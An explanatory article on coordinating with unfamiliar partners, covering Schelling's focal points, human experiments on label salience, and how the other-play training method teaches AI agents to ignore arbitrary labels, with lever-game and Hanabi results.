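# Using or ignoring arbitrary labels when coordinating with an unfamiliar partner

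## What is the problem of coordinating with a stranger, and where do labels come in?

A coordination problem arises when two or more agents want the same outcome and can reach it only if their choices fit together. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can get past each other if both keep left or both keep right, and it matters little which. Partners who can talk beforehand or have practised together manage this easily, but strangers may not. Game theorists have studied the strangers' version since the 1950s. Researchers who train AI agents have taken it up more recently, because agents that learn separately tend to settle such choices in incompatible ways.

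*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers who cannot confer each pull one lever. They receive the lever's reward if they pull the same one, and nothing otherwise. Nine of the levers have a reward of 1, and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

Suppose the strangers know the game only as a table of payoffs. Nine of the levers each pay 1 when both players choose it. Swapping any two of these leaves the table the same, so nothing in it can single one out. A player who wants one of the nine can only pick at random, and two players who both do that will match one time in nine, for an average payoff of about 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one with its payoff, so anybody who reads the table can find it. Other-play, the training method Hu and colleagues proposed, uses this fact.

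Real levers have features besides their payoffs, such as a position in the row or red paint on the handle. A *label* is a name, colour, position or other mark of an option that doesn't affect payoffs or how the game unfolds. If both strangers see the same row and one of the nine levers is red, they might both pull it and earn 1 instead of an average of 0.11. Much of the disagreement in this field is about when strangers can rely on labels in this way.

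### Focal points and conventions

People can often coordinate with a stranger without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes asking a sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut, where they would go to meet somebody in New York City. Neither person had been told where to meet, and they had no earlier understanding and no way to communicate. Any place would work as long as both people went there. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon as the time.

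Schelling called this sort of answer a *focal point*, an option that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Guessing where the other person would like to go doesn't help, because they are going wherever they think you will go. The option also has to be unique. A couple who lose each other in a department store can't rely on meeting at the lost-and-found if the store has several. A focal point doesn't always depend on a label, since the 0.9 lever stands out through its payoff alone.

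Grand Central stood out because of local circumstances, which Schelling described years later in an interview, Steelman's *Thomas Schelling* (2005). Many of the people he had asked were Yale students. Most students in New England then attended single-sex colleges, couples met in New York, and the trains all ran to Grand Central. When he tried the question on later students, they almost never gave that answer. The station still had its name and its clock, but the later students lacked the background that had made each earlier student confident about the others.

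An *arbitrary convention* is a shared rule that works only because both partners follow it, and a different rule would have worked as well. Driving on the right is an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention, most accounts share the idea that conventions are "up to us", meaning that neither human nor external nature determines them. People can sometimes find a focal point at a first meeting, but a convention usually needs some history, which can be short. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied partners who repeatedly play the same coordination game, unsure which of several good solutions the other will choose. In some of their examples, a precedent becomes the focal point.

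Machines readily learn arbitrary conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that must avoid a collision by swerving left or right, or by slowing down. Robots that train together learn to swerve to one side, but chance determines which side, so two robots from separate training runs crash half the time when paired.

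### The team game as a formal model

AI researchers usually describe such problems as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a team game in which each agent sees only part of the situation and all share one reward. At each step, every agent receives an observation, which may reveal only a little of the game's current state, and chooses an action. The agents' joint choice determines the reward and the next state (perhaps with an element of chance). An agent's *policy* gives the probability of each next action for every possible history of its own observations and actions. The *expected return*, J(π¹, π²), is the average total reward when the first agent follows policy π¹ and the second follows π². Many papers count later rewards for somewhat less than earlier ones.

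The lever game is about as small as a Dec-POMDP can be, with one state, one step and ten actions. If the first player pulls lever *k* with probability p<sub>k</sub>, the second pulls it with probability q<sub>k</sub>, and the lever pays r<sub>k</sub> when both pull it, then the expected payoff J is the sum of r<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub> over the ten levers. If both players choose evenly among the nine levers that pay 1, J is 9 × 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/9.

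A *symmetry* is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the probabilities of events and the rewards unchanged. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with its goal in the middle. Turning the map upside down and swapping the "up" and "down" controls leaves the robot with the same problem. In the lever game, each of the 362,880 (9 factorial) reshufflings of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. No symmetry moves the tenth lever, because that would change a payoff. The nine levers are indistinguishable in the exact sense that a symmetry can exchange any two of them, and only labels tell such options apart.

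### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

*Self-play* means training an agent with a partner, or scoring it with the partner it trained with. It has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In those two-player contests, one side's gain is the other's loss, so any optimal policy remains effective against any other, but this is not guaranteed in team games.

*Cross-play* is the test that exposes the trouble: it scores agents from separate training runs when they are paired together. For two trained pairs π and ρ, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define it as

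XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²) ],

so that each run supplies the first player once and the second player once. With many runs, the scores form a square table that has self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else. A large gap between the two averages means that the agents lean on conventions they formed in training. In the lever game, self-play agents score 1.0 on the diagonal. If each run settles on one of the nine levers at random, the rest of the table averages 0.11.

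Researchers nearly always run one piece of code several times with different random seeds, though real designers would each write their own. Wolski and colleagues tested how much this shortcut distorts results, using other-play in a cooperative game called Yokai. Across eleven versions of the code, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one. The small difference is reassuring, but it covers only one method in one game, and the comparison leaves out eleven other versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners.

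*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of finding a training method whose independently trained agents play well together the first time they meet. Hu and colleagues ask what learning rule designers should all adopt if each will build an agent for games that none of them knows yet. In the procedure Treutlein and colleagues describe, each designer trains a whole team by the agreed method, keeps one member and discards the rest. The remaining agents then play a single episode together. The designers can agree on the method in advance, but they cannot train their agents jointly, and in Hu and colleagues' version they have no common labels for states, observations or actions.

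Zero-shot coordination differs from learning a *best response*, the policy that scores highest against a known population of partners. Treutlein and colleagues show the difference with the levers. Suppose each agent in a self-play population has fixed on one of the nine levers that pay 1. The best response is to pull one of those nine, for instance at random, which earns about 0.11 on average. Pulling the tenth lever would earn nothing, because no agent in that population pulls it. In zero-shot coordination, the partner's training can also be chosen, so both agents can end up on the tenth lever and earn 0.9.

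Papers use the term "zero-shot coordination" differently. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for partners trained with the same algorithm, and uses "ad-hoc teamplay" when the partner may be anyone, including a person. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) applies "zero-shot coordination" to any unfamiliar partner, so its solutions include both methods that avoid conventions and methods that train an agent with a varied population. An agent can coordinate very well with partners trained by the same algorithm but badly with unfamiliar partners in general.

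### Hanabi

The lever game illustrates the problem but doesn't test skill, so researchers have mostly used Hanabi, a cooperative card game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and earns a point for each card correctly placed, so the maximum score is 25. The game is hard because players see everyone's cards except their own.

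On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding or by completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit. Losing the third life ends the game, and the published rules then give a score of 0. Much of the research instead counts the cards played up to then, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

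Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to convey the colour and rank of every card that matters. Good players therefore read more into a hint than it literally reveals. If a partner points out your one red card early in the game, it is probably playable, because your partner would otherwise have little reason to mention it. A stranger could follow that reasoning, but not some of the conventions that self-play produces. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

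"The fifth colour" is a label in the strict sense, because the five colours obey identical rules and any of their 120 permutations is a symmetry of the game. The ranks are not interchangeable, since a 1 must be played before a 2. Agents trained by the self-play method that Hu and colleagues used as a baseline averaged 23.97 points with their own partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method.

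People who play Hanabi have conventions too, but they share them. Dizdarević and colleagues collected more than 100,000 two-player games from the website hanab.live, all played using agreed techniques called the H-group conventions. The average score in the 1,858 games they published is 23.37.

### Should a stranger use labels at all?

Hu and colleagues accept that people solve problems like Schelling's, and attribute this to labels that carry meaning from a shared past. The designers in their setting have no such past. A program must store the ten levers in some order, and lever 3 in one team's code may be lever 8 in another's, so an agent that has learned to pull lever 3 has learned something about its own team's code. On this view, labels are arbitrary products of how each team represents the problem, and a method that relies on them will appear to work in the laboratory but fail in use,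 for instance among self-driving cars from several firms.

Relying on words is not much safer than relying on numbers. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on large language models, which learn a game's rules from a written description. When two signalling rules were equally good, many of the programs these models wrote used alphabetical order to choose between them, putting "cat" before "dog". An agent that read the same game in German would get the reverse order, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

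Schelling argued against game theorists who took it as an axiom that the names of strategies should not affect the outcome. Suppose I pick one card from a deck of 52 and you try to guess it, and we both want you to succeed. If we ignore what is printed on the cards, you have a 1 in 52 chance. We have to use the names to do any better. Schelling meant this as advice about correct play as well as an observation about people. Players who follow a theory of rational choice should do at least as well as they would without it, so the theory cannot require them to ignore details that would help them both.

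Both arguments seem right given their assumptions. Schelling's players have the same map and each knows the other has it, while Hu and colleagues' designers share only the abstract game. Which argument applies therefore depends on what an agent has in common with the partners it will actually meet. The Grand Central story can support either argument, because the label worked very well for one generation of students and hardly at all for the next.

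Discarding labels also makes coordination harder when the game gives players no other basis for choosing the same option. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Training can rule out habits such as "always pick green", but the players still need a way to settle on the same card. Without some other signal between them, they will match one time in five.

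Language-model agents fall between the two assumptions, because independent developers may well give them the same description in the same words. Hayler and colleagues found that this can help or hurt. In one small signalling game, separately written programs all paired the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2, in that order, and scored almost perfectly, while methods that ignore labels settle for a safe option worth less. In another game, one lever was worth 1.01 and another, worth slightly less, was marked with a big red arrow. Of the models tested, which are now about a year old, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs, and only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

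## How well do people coordinate by using labels?

Two players who choose at random among *n* options match with probability 1/*n*, which is 33% for three options and close to zero for a request such as "name any year". An agent that ignores labels can do no better when only the labels distinguish the options. People usually do much better. But in some simple games they do worse than they would by ignoring the labels, and one of these games is almost identical to the lever game.

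### Picking an answer and matching one

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put the same questions to two groups. People in the first group could answer however they liked. The experimenters paired each person in the second group with somebody else in the room, without revealing who it was, and asked both to try to give the same answer. The first group's answers show how often people agree by accident because they like the same things. Comparing the two groups shows how much more often people agree when they try to.

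The usual measure of agreement is the *coordination index*, the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If m<sub>j</sub> of the N people in a group gave answer *j*, the index is

c = Σ<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>j</sub> − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

There are N(N − 1) ways to draw one person and then another, and in m<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>j</sub> − 1) of these draws both people gave answer *j*. For a large group, the index is close to the sum of the squared shares. If 60% of people give one answer and 40% give another, the index is about 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. When people choose from a fixed list, researchers often multiply the index by the number of options, so that choosing at random gives a score of 1.

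The table gives the two most common answers to four of the questions, as reproduced in Geurts's (2015) lecture slides, *Common salience*. The chances of a match are approximate, calculated by squaring the share of each answer Geurts lists and adding the results.

| Request | Answers when picking | Answers when trying to match | Chance of a match, picking | Chance of a match, trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
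| Any flower | rose 35%, daffodil 14% | rose 67%, daisy 13% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Any year | 1971 8%, 1990 7% | 1990 61%, 2000 11% | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Any colour | blue 39%, red 33% | red 59%, blue 28% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Any positive number | 7 11%, 2 10% | 1 40%, 7 14% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The gain was largest on the question about years. People who simply picked a year scattered widely, and 1971 may have led because many of them were born around then. Most of those who were trying to match wrote 1990, which was probably the year of the experiment. For colours, more of the people who simply picked chose blue than red, but those who were trying to match chose red by two to one. So people who are trying to coordinate don't just report their own preference and hope that the other person shares it.

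### Odd ones out

People choosing from a short list can often match a partner by taking the option that differs from the rest. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, tested how reliably people do this. Students at the University of California, San Diego each received three cards and earned $5 if they chose the same card as an unseen partner. Everyone shuffled their cards first, so nobody could use a rule such as "take the first one".

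One set of cards named two little-known American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin. Of the students who played with these cards, 64% chose Tianjin, and two drawn at random would have matched 47% of the time. When other students saw Tianjin with two famous presidents, Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22% chose the city. The rest split almost evenly between the presidents, and the matching rate fell to 34%, about what random choice gives. When the better-known Shanghai replaced Tianjin, 38% chose it, and the matching rate was again close to chance.

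When the experimenters asked a separate group to find the odd one out, 80% named Tianjin in the set with Lincoln and Washington, and 92% named Shanghai. But in the coordination game, the famous names seem to have distracted people from a solution they could easily have found.

Photographs of three women and one man gave a similar result. When all four people were unknown, 57% of players chose the man, but when all four were celebrities, only 35% did. Players coordinated best when the photographs showed a famous man and three unknown women. He was the odd one out in both sex and fame, and 90% of players chose him, so two players would have matched about 82% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Labels can work extremely well, but it helps if every obvious way of using them leads to the same option.

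### An odd one out that pays slightly less

In the lever game, the option that stands out has the lower payoff. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) had 126 students at the University of Trento in Italy play eighteen games, each shown as three circles of the same colour with payoffs written inside. Players earned money only if they clicked on the same circle. One game was a version of the lever game in which two circles paid both players €10 and the third paid them €9.

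Of the 126 students, 17 (13.5%) chose the €9 circle, well below the 33% expected from random clicking. Two players who both choose it get €9 each, while two who pick at random between the €10 circles get €5 each on average. Faillo and colleagues' counts imply that two students drawn at random from those who saw the same arrangement would have earned about €4 each on average, less than half the €9 they could have earned without using any label.

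When the third circle paid €11 instead of €9, 96% of these students chose it, so they did not object to an option because it was unique. They seem to have had trouble recognising that the least attractive option could be the best one to agree on. Faillo and colleagues cite some support for this from van Elten and Penczynski (2015), who studied the messages that players of coordination games sent each other and found that very few mentioned how hard it is to agree on one of two equivalent options.

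Both partners saw the circles in the same positions, so they could have agreed on a €10 circle by position, and a few may have tried. Across all eighteen games, when the two equivalent circles were on the left and right, students choosing between them picked the left one 63% of the time. This raises the chance of a match from 50% to only 53%. When each student's choices were tested separately, only nine of the 126 showed a statistically significant preference for particular positions.

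Faillo and colleagues also calculate how strong a label would have to be to make the €9 circle unnecessary. If each player independently regards the same €10 circle as the obvious one with probability *q*, they match with probability q² + (1 − q)². This must reach 0.9 for the €10 circles to be worth as much as a certain €9, so *q* has to be about 0.95. The threshold is nearly the same in the original lever game with one red lever, if players who don't pull the red lever pull one of the other eight at random. Even the famous man among unknown women, at 90%, is below this threshold.

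How much players lose by ignoring labels therefore depends on what else the game offers. If two players must name a flower, they lose nearly everything without labels. If the game has a unique option worth 90% of the best payoff, and both players know to take it, only an exceptionally strong label would do better. Most of the students in Trento did not take the unique option, a €9 circle. Choosing it would have earned about €1.20 on average with a partner from this group, compared with about €4.30 for choosing a €10 circle at random.

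An earlier experiment gave more mixed results. Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010), as summarised by Faillo and colleagues, used games in which, for example, four options paid both players 10 and a fifth paid both 9. The experimenters gave the options distinct labels, but chose labels with no difference that comes easily to mind. In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the option worth 9. In Nottingham, players chose all the options about equally often, so only about a fifth would have chosen the option worth 9 in a game with five options.

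Bardsley and colleagues suggest that the other questions in each session may have caused the difference. The players in Amsterdam had also been answering questions in which the focal point was an odd one out, and this may have led them to look for one among the payoffs. If so, people can find the label-free solution when something prompts them to think about uniqueness, but many miss it without a prompt.

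### When the players want different things

The best-known evidence against focal points comes from *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008). Players often coordinated on a conspicuous label when the payoffs were equal, but even minute differences between the players' payoffs made labels much less effective. In one of the games, described by Faillo and colleagues, University of Chicago students chose between the Sears Tower, a famous local landmark, and the AT&T Building. They coordinated very successfully when the payoffs were equal, but did no better than chance when one player would earn slightly more at the Sears Tower and the other slightly more at the AT&T Building.

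In other games, Crawford and colleagues displayed the options as slices of a pie, one of them in a different colour. When that slice paid both players 5 and the other two paid 6 to one player and 5 to the other, 90% of people chose it. When it paid 7 and 5 and the others paid 6 and 7 in one order or the other, only 7% did. The colour was equally conspicuous in both games, but in the second the coloured slice gave the two players less equal payoffs than the other slices did.

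Labels can still help people coordinate when their interests conflict. Isoni and colleagues (2013), whose work Faillo and colleagues review, presented formally equivalent games as bargaining problems. Players coordinated better than chance even when they wanted different outcomes, though less well than when they wanted the same one.

These failures have limited bearing on the AI methods discussed here, because agents that share a single reward can't prefer different buildings. The Trento and Nottingham results, from games with equal payoffs, are better evidence that people can miss a good solution, because the players wanted exactly the same thing.

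### Could a machine predict the salient option?

To use labels to coordinate with people, an agent would have to predict which option they will choose. There are several explanations of how people find focal points, and each suggests a different way to predict this.

The simplest explanation of how people coordinate starts with what they would choose if they had no reason to coordinate. An option has *primary salience* if many people would pick it anyway. It has *secondary salience* if people choose it because they expect others to pick it. A machine could estimate primary salience by recording what people pick freely, and secondary salience by asking them to guess what others pick. Recording free picks would work for flowers, because the rose was the most common choice both among people picking freely and among those trying to match. For colours, it would suggest blue, although most people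 who are trying to match choose red. Guesses can mislead too. Among students given Buchanan, Pierce and Tianjin, 46% guessed that another person would pick Tianjin, but 64% chose it when they had to coordinate.

*Level-k reasoning* extends the same idea to several steps. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the partner, often at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the Trento game, if the partner clicks at random, choosing a €10 circle earns €3.33 on average and choosing the €9 circle earns €3, so players at level 1 and above avoid the €9 circle. This matches what most of the students did, but not the choices in Amsterdam. To apply the theory to labels, a machine would also need an estimate of which labels attract a level-0 player, and this may not carry over between games. Faillo and colleagues cite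 Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), who found that assuming a level-0 preference for odd-one-out labels gave poor predictions in other types of game.

In *team reasoning*, each player works out which rule would be best for the pair if both followed it, then follows that rule. If players have no common way to tell the €10 circles apart, "choose a €10 circle" is worth €5 on average and "choose the €9 circle" is worth €9, so a player using team reasoning chooses the €9 circle. The argument for the 0.9 lever is the same. A machine can easily do this calculation, but the result is a poor guide to what students in Trento will choose. Once labels are allowed, the calculation also depends on which differences people notice. For example, a program could identify an option as the only one with an odd number of letters in its name. A rule based on that would work perfectly if both players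 thought of it, but few people would.

Faillo and colleagues conclude that no single theory is likely to explain all of these results. They found that most students behaved as level-k theory predicts in some games and as team reasoning predicts in others. The students didn't divide clearly into two types, although fewer than 10% may have used team reasoning throughout. A machine would therefore need to predict how a particular game will make people think, because classifying its partner once wouldn't be enough.

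According to *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (2017), people tend to use different rules to identify the salient option when they choose from a fixed list than when they can give any answer. Data on which flowers people name when they can name any may therefore be little help in predicting which of four listed flowers they would choose.

### Differences between groups

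The people Schelling asked about New York show that a focal point can disappear within a generation. There is less controlled evidence about differences between countries, and it is hard to interpret. Bardsley and colleagues gave their Dutch players a list of four capitals and one smaller city: Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon, Madrid and Mannheim. Gneezy and Rottenstreich report that only 17% of the Dutch players guessed that somebody else would pick Mannheim, but 44% chose it when they were trying to match. The English players had a list with Berlin, Calais, Paris, Prague and Rome. Calais was the only city that wasn't a capital, but 51% of these players guessed Paris and 61% chose it when trying to match.

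The Dutch and English groups saw different lists, so their answers don't establish that Dutch people look for the odd one out and English people for the most famous option. Only the English list included Paris, which may be more prominent than any city on the Dutch list. An experiment would have to give both groups the same lists and the same surrounding questions to separate the effect of nationality from the effect of the options.

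Bardsley and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion. Most players within each group used the same approach, and it suited the questions they were given. An outsider would still have to work out which approach a group was using. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that the language models they tested did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

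## How does other-play train agents to ignore labels?

A designer who can't predict which labels a partner will notice can train an agent to ignore them. In ordinary self-play, both partners see the same labels, so any habit they share will work, including "always pull lever 3". Other-play randomly shuffles the partner's labels. The partner follows the same policy, but its lever 3 may now be the agent's lever 8. Habits that depend on a particular label then fail during training, so the agent has to find something else to coordinate on.

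### Relabelling a game and a policy

The method needs an exact account of which labels can be exchanged. A relabelling φ pairs each state with a state, each action with an action and each observation with an observation, leaving none out and using none twice. Hu and colleagues call it a symmetry if it meets three conditions for all states s and s′, actions a, observations o and agents i:

- Transitions: P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a). The relabelled action, taken in the relabelled state, leads to the relabelled next state with the same probability as before.
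- Rewards: R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s). The relabelled events pay the same.
- Observations: O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i). Each agent is as likely to see the relabelled observation as it was to see the original.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) also requires that a state and its relabelled counterpart be equally likely at the start. Φ denotes the set of all symmetries of a game.

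Turning the robot's map upside down without also swapping its controls breaks the first condition, because "up" would then move the robot down.

A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If τ is an agent's history of observations and actions, the relabelled policy φ(π) satisfies

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ).

φ(π) does under the new labels what π does under the old ones. For example, a Hanabi policy π might answer a red hint by discarding the first card and a blue hint by playing the second. If φ swaps red and blue, φ(π) discards the first card after a blue hint and plays the second after a red one. A team that all uses π scores exactly as well as a team that all uses φ(π), but in a team that mixes the two, players with different policies misread each other's red and blue hints.

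A policy is called *equivariant* if it stays the same after any relabelling, meaning that φ(π) = π for every symmetry φ in Φ. For example, "hint the colour of your partner's playable card" is the same policy after red and blue change places. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) distinguish equivariant policies from colour-blind ones in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*. A colour-blind policy would act the same way whatever the colour, while an equivariant one changes its action to match, hinting green for a green card and blue for a blue one. An equivariant policy can use colours as long as it gives no colour a special meaning of its own.

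### What the agents maximise

Self-play looks for the joint policy π = (π¹, π²) with the highest expected return J(π¹, π²). Other-play replaces this with

J<sub>OP</sub>(π) = E<sub>φ∼Φ</sub> [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ].

Here φ∼Φ means that φ is a symmetry drawn at random, with every symmetry equally likely, and E is the average over those draws. The first player uses π¹ unchanged, and the second uses π² relabelled by φ. A joint policy scores well only if π¹ works well, on average, with all the relabelled versions of π².

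Forkel and colleagues give a small example in which two players each choose one of three actions. They get 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third action, they get 1. The game has two symmetries, one that changes nothing and one that swaps the first two actions. A plan for both players to choose the first action earns 2 in self-play, but under other-play the partner switches to the second action half the time, so the average is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. A plan for both to choose the third action earns 1 in either case. Self-play therefore settles on one of the first two actions, while other-play settles on the third.

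### Why this objective suits strangers

The formula relabels only the second player, but Hu and colleagues' first proposition shows that relabelling both players gives the same return, so neither player's labels are treated as the true ones. The other-play return equals the ordinary return when each player independently draws a symmetry at random before the game and plays their half of π under it. In symbols, J<sub>OP</sub>(π) = J(π<sub>Φ</sub>), where each player in π<sub>Φ</sub> uses a uniform mixture of all the relabelled versions of its policy.

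The proof starts from the fact that applying the same symmetry to both players never changes their score, because the game itself stays the same. An extra random symmetry φ₁ can therefore go on both sides:

E J(π¹, φ₂(π²)) = E J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²))).

The second player now has two relabellings, one on top of the other. But if you take every symmetry in Φ and follow each with the same φ₁, you get the whole of Φ again in a different order. Whatever φ₁ happens to be, the combination is still a uniformly random symmetry, so it can be replaced by a single independent draw:

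E J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²))) = E J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²)).

On the right-hand side, the two players' labels are unrelated. An agent that maximises J<sub>OP</sub> therefore maximises its score with a copy of itself that has learned the same policy under unrelated labels.

The second proposition is about how each designer chooses a learning rule, which takes a game and returns a policy. Hu and colleagues call a pair of learning rules a *meta-equilibrium* if neither designer could expect a higher payoff by being the only one to switch rules. They argue that a designer whose partner uses other-play can do no better than to use it too, and that no other meta-equilibrium gives a higher payoff.

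If the game comes without labels, a learning rule cannot favor π over φ(π), so it must produce all the relabelled versions with equal probability. Every possible rule therefore amounts to some uniform mixture π<sub>Φ</sub>, and by the first proposition, other-play finds the mixture with the highest return. This argument assumes a single best policy. Treutlein and colleagues later showed that when several policies tie, two designers who both use other-play can end up with incompatible policies.

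The argument also depends on the designers having no labels in common. If they shared labels, a learning rule could use them to select one version of a policy over the others, and that rule might then outperform other-play.

### The lever game, solved

Suppose the first player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability x, and the second with probability y. Random relabelling spreads the rest of each player's choices evenly over the nine levers that pay 1. The other-play return is then

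J<sub>OP</sub> = 0.9xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)/9.

The first term is the payoff from both pulling the 0.9 lever. The second covers the case where both avoid it and match one time in nine. The return is highest when x = y = 1, where it is 0.9. If both players always avoid the 0.9 lever, the return is 0.11. Neither player can improve on that alone, because pulling the 0.9 lever earns nothing unless the partner pulls it too. So the lever game has both a good and a poor meta-equilibrium, and other-play selects the good one.

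Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game from 30 random starting points. The other-play agents settled on the 0.9 lever, which a method that maximises the team's own score would never choose. They scored 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs. The self-play agents scored 1 in training but, as expected, failed with agents from other runs.

Other-play agents ignore the levers' labels but still use a difference in payoff to coordinate. The formula also shows that the odd lever would remain their best choice if its payoff dropped from 0.9 to anything above 1/9. For example, they would pull a unique lever worth 0.12 even if the other nine were worth 1 each.

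### How the training works

Averaging over every symmetry would be slow in a large game, so other-play samples them. At the start of each episode, the training program independently draws one symmetry for each agent. Each agent then sees and acts in its own relabelled version of the game until the episode ends.

In Hanabi, this means each agent sees the colours scrambled in its own way. Suppose one agent holds a red card, and the program shows red to its partner as green. The partner chooses "hint green". The program translates this back into a red hint, carries it out in the real game, and shows it to the agent holding the card, for whom red may appear as yellow. If the partner had wanted "green" to mean "discard your first card", the message would have arrived as a random colour, so over many episodes the agents would gain nothing from the habit. The agent still learns from the hint which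 of its cards share a colour, because relabelling doesn't change which cards match.

Other-play leaves the true rules and rewards unchanged, so designers can add it to almost any self-play method. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee an equivariant policy, because the agent's network has to learn from examples that the colours are interchangeable and may learn this imperfectly. Treutlein and colleagues define a broader version of the objective that also allows symmetries that swap the players. The usual training technique doesn't always work for that version, because the best policy may need to choose at random and many standard methods produce deterministic policies.

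Since an agent's relabelling lasts for the whole episode, the players' choices can still give a label meaning during play. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with three equal levers and two rounds, in which players earn 1 for each match and see each other's first choice before the second round. The best other-play policy starts by pulling a lever at random. If the players match, both repeat their choice. If they don't, both pull the one lever that neither has pulled. They match a third of the time in the first round and always in the second, for an average total of 4/3.

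### The 2020 Hanabi results

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in two-player Hanabi, using the 120 permutations of the colours as the symmetries. They added it to a self-play method from Hu and Foerster (2019), *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which was then the strongest learning method for Hanabi.

Agents that learn by trial and error must sometimes try random actions to discover better ones, but a partner can't learn much from an action that may have been random. The Simplified Action Decoder addresses this by showing the partner, during training, both the action the agent took and the action the agent currently rates as best. After training, the agent stops taking random actions, so the two are always the same and the partner no longer needs the extra information.

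Hu and colleagues also tried adding an *auxiliary task*, an extra task that shapes what the network learns. The agent had to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown. They tested four methods by training with and without other-play, and with and without the auxiliary task. For each method, they trained 12 models, three from each of four network designs, and had every pair of models play 10,000 games.

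| Method | Score with own partner | Score with other models | The same, without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Base method + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| Base method + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| Base method + auxiliary task + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points when added to the base method and by more than 4 when added to the version with the auxiliary task. It lowered agents' scores with their own partners by at most 0.04 points. Agents in the lever game give up a tenth of the payoff to avoid relying on labels, but Hanabi has so many other ways to communicate that agents lose almost nothing by giving up private meanings for colours.

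The auxiliary task alone improved cross-play slightly more than other-play alone did, even though the task has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. Much of the original incompatibility must therefore have come from something other than arbitrary colour codes, or at least be fixable without relabelling.

Even with other-play, agents trained with the base method scored over 8 points lower with strangers than with their own partners. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues re-examined these 12 models and found that mismatched pairs lost all their lives in 30.8% of games. One poor model accounts for some of the gap, as the last column shows. Network size also seems to matter. The models with the simplest design coordinated almost perfectly with each other, while larger networks found more varied strategies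 and agreed less often.

The benefit also depends on the underlying algorithm. When Muglich, Forkel and colleagues added the same colour permutations to a different standard algorithm, the cross-play score rose only from 4.02 to 8.61. Forkel and colleagues have reached 24.45 without supplying any symmetries, so the 2020 scores are no longer the best.

Hu and colleagues had first tried other approaches, including training agents by level-k reasoning, starting from an agent that acts at random. Over ten levels, the cross-play score never rose above 6.87. The method would also fail in the lever game, where the agents would avoid the 0.9 lever for the same reason that level-k players avoid the €9 circle.

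Agents trained in groups scored better, with two separately trained groups of four getting about 20 points when they played with each other. But the groups used colour hints in quite different ways, and they did well together mainly because they seldom gave them. Such an agent could be hard for a person to play with, which was a concern because Hu and colleagues went on to test their best other-play agent with human players.

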